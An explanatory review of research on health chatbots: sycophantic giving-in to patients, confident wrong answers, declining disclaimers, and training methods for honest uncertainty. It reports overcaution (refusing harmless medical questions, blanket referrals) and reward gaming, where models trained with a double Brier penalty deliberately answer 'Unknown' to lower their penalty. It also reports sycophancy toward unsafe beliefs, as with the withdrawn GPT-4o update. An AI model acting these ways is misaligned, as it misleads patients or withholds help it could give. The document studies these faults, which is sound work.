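*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give in to patients who press for unnecessary treatment. Nineteen models played an emergency doctor, with instructions to be empathetic and follow clinical guidelines, while another model played a patient who kept asking for the treatment over ten exchanges. The models gave in to 44.0% of patients who wanted a CT scan for a low-risk headache, 37.9% who wanted antibiotics for sinusitis and 27.2% who wanted opioids for back pain.

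The researchers tested the models in October 2025, and the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, while Mistral Medium 3.1 did so in all 75 of its encounters. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of the requests for headache scans. The patient's tactic made little difference, as fear, persistence, supposed studies and two other approaches each worked 35% to 39% of the time.

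In the headache case, a sycophantic model gives in to the patient's fear of a tumour and withdraws its justified advice that no scan is needed. This is the opposite of false reassurance. Training a chatbot to sound less certain might not fix this, or might make it worse if the chatbot treated every objection as a reason for more doubt.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, also tested the opposite danger, including cases where patients play down serious symptoms. They wrote 600 dialogues in which a user defends an unsafe belief over five turns, and ran them on 20 models, most open-weight. A physician checked the safe answer for every case.

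| Turn | What the user does | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

Most models could give the safe answer at the start, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the later failures. The apparent recovery at turn 3 is misleading, because 46.3% of those replies were ambiguous, and many mentioned a risk without clearly rejecting the belief. Many of the unsafe replies also contained warnings, but Joy and Farhan still counted a reply as unsafe if it helped the user go ahead. Counting hedges could make such replies look cautious.

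*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. Across five languages, models responded ambiguously to false claims and obscured their disagreement with affirming phrases.

A chatbot may also accept a false idea that the user never argues for. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked models for text explaining, for example, why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Both names refer to the same drug, known in Britain as paracetamol. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47.

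Chen and colleagues call this sycophancy because the models had the information to tell that the premise was false. It could also be obedience, since the user asks for a piece of writing and doesn't object to anything. When the prompt said that the model could refuse and told it to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason, so they had the knowledge but had not used it without that prompting.

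### Facts, decisions and honest changes of mind

Newer models resist pressure much better on plain facts. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed eight current models towards a chosen answer for three turns. The models ended up accepting a false answer to common factual and clinical questions in 1.3% of conversations. When users wanted approval for a personal choice related to mental health, the models gave it in 77.0% of conversations.

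Medical advice often falls between these two cases. A model can recall whether acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, but whether to wait another day with a headache depends on the person and on incomplete evidence. This may help explain why the models in *MedPRESS* gave in so often, although they were also mostly smaller than Yang's.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish between abandoning a known answer and deferring on a question the model can't solve. On difficult logic puzzles, models accepted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5% when they could. The researchers also ran two models at maximum reasoning effort, and neither gave in on these puzzles at that setting. When a model deferred on a puzzle it couldn't solve, its first fault may have been overconfidence. If it gave a firm answer it couldn't support and then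 adopted the user's equally unsupported one, it should have admitted its doubt before the user objected.

Changing an answer can also be the right response. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that, after pushback, models with enough space to reason corrected their own mistakes more often than they abandoned correct answers, and it recommended that tests report both. In *SycoEval-EM* and *MedPRESS* the patient is always wrong, so a chatbot that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. That chatbot would be dangerous if a real patient objected that it had overlooked a blood thinner.

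### Where giving in comes from

The medical tests measure whether finished models give in to pressure, but not how they learned to do so. Yao and colleagues provide better evidence of this because they compared models at successive stages of training. Every base model already tended to follow a claim placed before the question, and a professor's claim influenced it more than an unreliable person's. Raters can't have created that tendency, because the base models had not yet been trained on anyone's preferences.

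The habit of dropping an answer when the user objects had a different origin. It was largely absent from base models but appeared in every later version, including some trained only to imitate example answers, so preference training can't be the sole cause. Such training could still strengthen the habit, just as a slight preference for plain answers can grow when a chatbot is optimised to satisfy it.

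### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy in a widely used chatbot is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers on too much attention to short-term feedback.

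OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good user results.

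This is stronger evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer than a laboratory experiment would be, because the ratings affected both the training and the decision to release the model. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI also says that users' saved memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, which fits the later results on profiles.

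The episode provides little evidence about confident health answers. OpenAI says such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, and its safety tests include questions about health, but it does not report whether the update made medical advice less accurate or more certain. One fault it describes, "validating doubts", could make an anxious patient more uncertain. The company could not have known from a thumbs-up alone whether a user had enjoyed being agreed with or had wanted a firm answer.

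## Do today's chatbots sound sure when they are wrong about health?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that patients would often find it hard to tell a wrong health answer from a right one by its wording, as we'd expect if training has taught chatbots to hide doubt. But the best data on wording come mainly from general knowledge questions. The studies also observed finished chatbots without varying their training, so none shows whether raters' preferences or something else caused the behaviour.

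### Wrong answers without a hedge

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. On 30 and 31 May 2026, the researchers put 142 factual questions to five models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the answers expressed only as much doubt as an ordinary user would see.

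The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), so their wording gave some indication of accuracy. Still, 40% of unhedged answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged ones.

A hedge changes the odds that an answer is wrong as follows:

$$\text{odds after the hedge} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})}$$

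Here the fraction is 24.7/11.1, or about 2.2. If a more accurate chatbot hedged at the same rates but was wrong only one time in ten, a hedged answer would have about a 20% chance of being wrong, while an unhedged answer would still have about a 9% chance.

The models also answered a version of each question with a key detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led referred to him only as "this chief." The models asked for the detail or declined to answer 34% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of the guesses were wrong. They stated an assumption or pointed out the missing detail in only 27 of 471 guesses, and their wrong guesses contained hedges about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions. A chatbot that behaved this way with a patient could recommend a painkiller without mentioning that it had assumed the patient took no blood thinner.

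Only 28 of the 142 questions were clinical, all from an exam, and Sadi and colleagues report no separate hedging rate for them. The raters did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so somewhat fewer than 75.3% of the wrong answers were stated plainly. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers without a hedge varied by model, from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

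Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The usual problem was a plain statement, which players in the capital-city game had trusted about as much as one that included "I'm certain".

### Confidence scores on medical questions

Two medical studies measured confidence as a number. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 2,000 simulated patient questions about radiology reports and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. The study found clinically significant errors in 131 answers. Among these answers, the share rated 8 or higher was 94% for GPT-4o mini, 100% for Grok 4 and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

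Those percentages alone don't show how well confidence tracked accuracy, because correct answers might have received even higher scores. Serious errors were rare, at about 1% of the 12,000 answers. A patient would not normally see the score, and a model could rate its confidence 9 out of 10 but still write "this probably means".

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) compared confidence directly with accuracy in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. They asked eight open models questions about medical images, repeating each question 20 times, and measured a model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, had an average confidence of 95% but was right 65% of the time. These results concern small and medium-sized models reading scans,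 which is harder than answering most written health questions.

### Two refusals in 250 answers

In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that the advice could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The chatbots consistently answered with confidence and few caveats, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, BMJ Group's account of the study in BMJ Open. If the good and bad answers sounded equally sure, readers couldn't have told them apart by tone.

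Meta AI gave the only two refusals among the 250 answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) reports that it declined to give information about illegal steroid use and told someone asking about chemotherapy alternatives to consult a medical professional. Nicholas Tiller, one of the researchers, thought both responses were reasonable.

Neither refusal was an admission that the chatbot didn't know the answer, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how honest chatbots are about doubt. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because some of the questions should be answered. The best answer to whether 5G causes cancer is a firm no, and a question about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits calls for correcting the premise. The researchers wrote their questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the share of bad answers to everyday health questions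 is probably lower than half. Developers have also updated many of the models since.

### Choosing a diagnosis too early

A patient's first message rarely contains everything a doctor would need to make a diagnosis. Rao, Esmail and colleagues studied this stage in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (JAMA Network Open, 2026). During 2025 they tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from a medical manual. The models received each case in steps and had to list the possible diagnoses, choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment.

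Models often failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses. Once the models had all the relevant facts, they named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work. Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open, while models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

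The scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they first appear, because a list passed only if it contained every correct diagnosis and no incorrect one. A model failed if it named only five of six correct diagnoses, or if it named all six and added an incorrect seventh. Adding a seventh would mean the model was too slow to narrow the list, which is the opposite of settling too early. In the study's regression on accuracy, lists of diagnoses scored only about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses, so many of the failed lists were probably partly right.

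The study also did not measure how confident the answers sounded, and no doctors worked through the cases for comparison. The researchers left optional reasoning modes off, although models designed for reasoning did better overall. Still, the models were least reliable when the facts were incomplete, which is when a patient most needs to hear about other possibilities.

### Putting risk into words

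A chatbot may also have a good estimate of a risk but describe it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated sets of risk estimates, such as 100 estimates of a patient's chance of having cancer. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. A score of 1 meant that a model used the whole range of phrases and their order always matched the numbers.

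GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty. None of the nine models scored above 0.40 for uncertainty, and all of them defaulted to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". They also all tended to overstate likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so negligibly. Giving the models precomputed summary statistics did not help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words. A chatbot like this could correctly tell a patient that a tumour is unlikely but fail to convey how strong the evidence for that estimate is.

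The low uncertainty scores are partly due to the scoring method, which penalised models for not using every phrase. When the researchers instead scored the phrases against the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The estimates also differed less in precision than the seven phrases suggest. For a risk near 50%, their standard deviation ranged from just under two to about seven percentage points, so one moderate phrase may have suited many of them.

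### The decline of "I'm not a doctor"

Chatbots once told users more often that they weren't qualified to give medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 questions that patients commonly search for to 17 models, three times each, between February and April 2025. (This is a different Sharma from the one who led the sycophancy study.) They grouped the models by year of release:

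| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so the newer models may still have given it.

The decline is less smooth than it appears in the table. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If that year's nine models had equal weight, it accounted for about 6.4 of the year's 7.5 percentage points. The study reports a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure doesn't match the study's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type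 of image, and an equally weighted average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

Newer models don't continue a simple downward trend. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, asked 41 models for advice on 19 mental health cases, each described by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Disclaimers appeared in 11% of the 35,055 answers, with no clear pattern across generations. The table shows some of the most recent models in the study:

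| Model | Disclaimer to patients | Patients told to see a professional | Clinicians told to consult a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 99% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% | 54% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 99% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4% | 100% | 84% |

The two studies' disclaimer rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different questions and detected disclaimers in different ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 81% of its mental health answers in the first study but in 12% of its answers to patients in the second.

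### Why a disclaimer isn't a measure of doubt

"I'm not a doctor" describes the chatbot and is true whether its answer is right or wrong. If a chatbot adds this disclaimer to every answer, the fraction in the formula above equals 1, and reading the disclaimer leaves the odds of an error unchanged. Qwen 3.5 Plus came close, giving a disclaimer in 91% of its answers.

A disclaimer could help users spot doubtful answers if chatbots added it only to those answers, but they seem to add it based on the subject or its seriousness. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found more disclaimers in answers about images that showed serious disease. An obvious cancer may be easier to identify than a harmless shadow, so a more serious finding isn't necessarily a more doubtful one.

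A chatbot can seem cautious because it warns users about danger, yet give no sign of which of its claims might be false. The five models that left three-quarters of their wrong answers unhedged included a safety caveat in at least 90% of their answers to questions such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia.

The loss of stock disclaimers is therefore weak evidence that chatbots have become more overconfident. In the image tests, more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. Removing them may still matter to someone who would mistake a chatbot for a clinician without a disclaimer.

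### Too much caution

Some chatbots are too cautious and refuse harmless medical questions. *CLINIC* (2025) tested models on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill cancer cells". Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-R1 refused most often, while GPT-4o-mini was among the models that refused least.

Referral is far more common than refusal. In the mental health study, models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. These rates may be appropriate, because treatment was a reasonable option in 17 of the 19 cases. The AI judge that counted the referrals also found more than human coders did in a validation sample (85% compared with 74%). But GPT-5.6 Sol referred every patient, including those with ordinary grief or mild stress, so its referrals couldn't help people tell whether their problem needed treatment.

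The models also left information out of their answers to patients that they gave to clinicians. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models included the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. The figure for patients rose to 79% when they asked specifically about medication, so most models could supply the information but didn't do so unless asked. This difference may have been justified, because the clinicians' messages named the diagnosis while the patients' messages only described symptoms.

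Some of the caution was specific enough to be useful. Of 541 answers about generalised anxiety that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drug wasn't a first choice. A patient can learn from these warnings what the risk is and which treatment it applies to, which isn't possible from a general referral.

A chatbot can also decline to answer too often and still make things up. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* tested six chatbots on 62 questions about cancer. The chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time, and 19% of all responses contained invented or incorrect information. The researchers categorized answers with phrases such as "It is not clear" separately from answers with "no issues", so honest doubt could count as a defect.

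Models show the same mixture of faults in medical triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models recommended unnecessary care in some cases and missed needed care in others. Making such a model more cautious about everything might catch some of the missed cases but would also send more people to appointments they don't need.

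## Can training reward honest uncertainty without making health answers useless?

Patients need chatbots to hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, which is harder to train than hedging more often. Researchers have tried to produce this selective hedging by correcting reward models, rewarding chatbots for stating their confidence accurately, giving raters better criteria, and rewriting finished answers. The largest improvements in calibration come from rewards that compare a chatbot's stated confidence with a known correct answer. Many health questions have no such answer, which is the main obstacle to using these rewards in medicine.

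### Correcting the reward model's scores

Leng and colleagues, who showed that reward models favour high confidence scores, propose two remedies. The first is to retrain an existing reward model. They take pairs of answers in which one clearly beat the other, and make a copy of each answer with a random high confidence score and another with a random low one. The reward model then learns from this loss:

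$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{chosen, high}} - r_{\text{chosen, low}}\bigr) \;-\; \log\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{rejected, low}} - r_{\text{rejected, high}}\bigr)$$

This method applies the usual preference loss twice, each time to two copies of one answer with different stated confidence. The first term trains the model to score the high-confidence copy higher for the answer that raters chose, and the second trains it to score the low-confidence copy higher for the answer they rejected.

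The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score while the chatbot is training. The researchers remove the confidence statement, score the rest of the answer, and compare that base score with a running average of recent scores:

$$\text{reward} = \text{base score} + 2 \times (\text{base score} - \text{running average}) \times (\text{confidence} - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 1, a good answer with a base score of 2 and a poor one with a base score of 0 earn these rewards:

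| Answer | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (base score 2) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Poor (base score 0) | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The chatbot therefore gets a higher reward for stating high confidence in good answers and low confidence in poor ones. But the adjustment changes in a straight line with stated confidence, so a chatbot that maximized its reward would always claim either 100% or 0% confidence.

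Both remedies reduced calibration error in Llama-3-8B. The table gives the error in percentage points when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning. All three versions were trained to state their confidence.

| Test | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| School science (SciQ) | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
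| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Professional exams, including medicine | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Accuracy changed little, and the retrained reward model didn't make the chatbot worse at general conversation. But an error of 33 points on the professional exams is still very large. The chatbot had become less overconfident on average, but on those exams it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

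A more basic weakness is that neither method checks whether an answer is true. The first treats the answer that raters chose as correct, and the second does the same for any answer that scores above average. If a persuasive falsehood gets a base score of 2, the chatbot earns 2.8 for stating it with 90% confidence, the same as for a true answer. Raters do make such mistakes: crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in Hosking's assertive texts. These methods can stop a reward model from favouring confidence for its own sake, but they also encourage confidence in any falsehood that raters like.

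### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues, who measured how heavily five reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure", removed most of that penalty without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, then converts the list into a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers, did the same for plain versions of those answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the "hedging direction". They then removed the part of each new answer's list that lay along it:

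$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

$h$ is the original list, $p$ is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and $p \cdot h$ measures how far the answer lies along that direction. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes all of the part of $h$ along $p$ and leaves everything at right angles to $p$ unchanged.

The table shows each model before and after the change. The first results column shows the average fall in accuracy across four question sets when the right answer contains a hedge. The other two columns come from the MMLU exam, and the last covers only questions the model ranked correctly.

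| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Plain right answer beats hedged right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 38% → 49% | 64% → 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 3% → 83% | 99.5% → 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 6% → 70% | 99.8% → 70% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 28% → 80% | 96% → 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 2% → 47% | 99.7% → 65% |

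The fall in accuracy almost disappeared, but the models' preference for plain correct answers also weakened. Where Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked the answers correctly, it now scored the hedged version of the right answer higher than the plain one on about a third of questions, so a chatbot trained on its scores might hedge even when it could answer correctly. Still, the model had become more selective, since it scored the hedged version higher about two-thirds of the time when it had ranked the answers wrongly. Before the change, it had almost always scored the plain version higher in both cases.

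The researchers also tried removing the directions for the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", but removing too much was counterproductive. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the label it preferred and whether it could answer the question rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with full removal ($\alpha = 1$), then fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Developers would therefore have to tune the strength of removal for each reward model.

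Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the corrected scores, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown. They also used the same phrase to find the hedging direction and to run the main test. The change was not limited to that phrase, though. When the corrected and original models disagreed on a broader set of answers, GPT-5.1 judged that the corrected models favoured more uncertain answers. The same technique failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right. A developer could correct the penalty for hedging and still have a chatbot that agrees with a patient's mistaken belief.

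### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the correct answer is known, a developer can reward honest confidence directly with a proper scoring rule, which gives a model its best average score when it states its true chance of being right. A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

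Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. Stating 1.0 costs nothing when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the average cost is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first part doesn't depend on the confidence the chatbot states, and the second part is zero only when $q = p$. The penalty is therefore lowest when the chatbot states its confidence honestly.

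Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises near-certain mistakes even more heavily. They trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, then tested it on multiple-choice medical exam questions it had not trained on. Its calibration error there fell from 44.8 to 11.5 points, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. Its confidence also became somewhat better at separating correct medical answers from wrong ones, with a correct answer receiving higher confidence than a wrong one 66% of the time, up from 51%.

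They also compared their method with Leng's two on the trivia questions:

| Method | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence training | 34.6 | 63% |
| Leng's retrained reward model | 32.6 | 57% |
| Leng's adjusted reward | 36.1 | 53% |
| Logarithmic scoring rule | 2.3 | 63% |

This comparison favours the scoring rule, which was trained with the trivia set's correct answers, while Leng's methods don't need any. It suggests that correct answers improve training a lot, and that raters' preferences are a poor substitute when those answers are available.

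### When a chatbot can game the reward

A scoring rule can backfire if the chatbot chooses its answer and its confidence together. Under the Brier score alone, the easiest way to avoid any cost is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevented this by fixing the answer first and rewarding only the confidence that followed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead added a point for being right:

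$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A chatbot that states its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing. The chatbot therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

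Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. This resembles a patient leaving out a relevant medicine, because in both cases the model has to notice that information is missing. They then tested the model on similar questions from HotpotQA and on six other question sets, including trivia, maths and science.

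| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the other tests, the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while the combined reward roughly halved the original error. The remaining error of 21 points is still large, so calibration learned on general questions may not be good enough for medicine.

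Tan and colleagues (2026) worked out which weightings of correctness and the Brier penalty a model can game. If the Brier penalty counts double and the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving that answer with honest confidence scores $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$ on average. This is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose with 0% confidence, which scores zero.

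They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards and found the predicted behaviour. These are its accuracies on questions from which the researchers had randomly removed two of the source paragraphs:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
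| Right answers, logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Models sometimes gamed the reward by replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. In a health chatbot, this would look like honest caution, but the patient would miss an answer the model could have given. Developers should therefore check whether a chatbot that has started admitting doubt still tries to answer hard questions.

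### What counts as a correct health answer?

These rewards depend on judging whether each answer is right. That is easy for a multiple-choice exam and sometimes possible for a diagnosis. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a betting-style confidence reward for systems that make clinical decisions. *CARE* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about medical images, scores open-ended answers by how much of a reference answer they contain. This could work for naming an abnormality on a scan, but a reply about a headache might contain every word of the reference and still give false reassurance.

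The cause of a week-long headache may never be known, and even a correct guess can be stated with too much confidence. One solution would be to score the chatbot over many similar patients whose diagnoses are known. It could then learn that 70%, for example, is the right confidence for this kind of message. But someone would have to collect those outcomes, and patients whose headaches go away often never get a diagnosis.

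Most health answers also contain several claims of different kinds. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence score to every sentence and rewards each one separately. This would let a chatbot express confidence that most headaches are harmless, but uncertainty about what is causing a particular user's headache. Advice such as "see a GP if painkillers aren't helping" is harder to score because it can be more or less sensible, but not true or false.

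Doctors could judge how sensible the advice is, but they don't always agree. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical problems, treats physicians' disagreement as a sign that a case is ambiguous instead of assigning every case one right answer. A reward could also reflect that disagreement. If seven in ten doctors would send the patient to a GP and the other three to hospital, the chatbot could get the highest reward for recommending the GP while saying that the choice is close.

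Disagreement among doctors may reflect an incomplete question more than a gap in medical knowledge. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians grading answers in HealthBench disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context. When the only uncertainty came from medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. A reward based on such disagreement would therefore barely reflect the limits of medical knowledge. However, the physicians were judging whether answers met set criteria, so their disagreement about urgency might follow a different pattern.

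Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with confidence close to zero. The first response is better for a patient if the chatbot also asks for the missing fact, but a reward for naming the right diagnosis would give no credit for asking.

### Better instructions for raters

Many health questions have no answer key, so developers will still need people to judge the answers. Physicians can catch medical errors that other raters miss, but hiring them doesn't settle how to rate an answer that expresses uncertainty. In the HealthBench results, physicians disagreed most when information was missing, which is when a chatbot most needs to hedge or ask a question.

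Clear instructions might reduce that disagreement. A developer could tell raters to prefer a clarifying question when the missing fact would change the advice, and to mark down claims that are more certain than the facts allow. Raters could also check the medical claims before giving an overall score. The evidence for these steps is indirect. Crowdworkers' scores reflected errors better when the workers looked for errors first, and hedges didn't sway people who had a reference answer. Neither experiment tested instructions about uncertainty.

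### Checklists as rewards

A checklist makes such instructions specific to each question. HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with criteria written by physicians, and an AI grader can use criteria like these to award points during training. *InfiMed-ORBIT*, a checklist-based training method, shows how they can reward a well-placed hedge. Its 2025 paper gives the example of a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. Three of the 15 criteria were:

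| Criterion | Points | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the tea works as well as other antidepressants | −10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that it may support mood but isn't enough on its own | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Discusses the trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effect | +7 | Not met | Met |

On these criteria, the original answer scores −10 and the trained model's answer scores 15. The trained model refused to give a definitive statement, described the supporting evidence as limited, and recommended involving a clinician if the person was being treated for depression. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, so it shows what a checklist can reward but not how often training produces such an answer.

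Doctors' time is expensive, so developers are looking for cheaper ways to produce grading criteria. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) replaces separate criteria for each question with general ones that work across many questions. Models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on criteria people had written for each question. *ConRub-Med* (2026) combines criteria from several AI models, and two medical experts found the combined criteria more clinically relevant than those from a single model. *ConRub-Med* also warns, in its ethical statement, that mistakes in the criteria or the grading can become part of what a chatbot learns.

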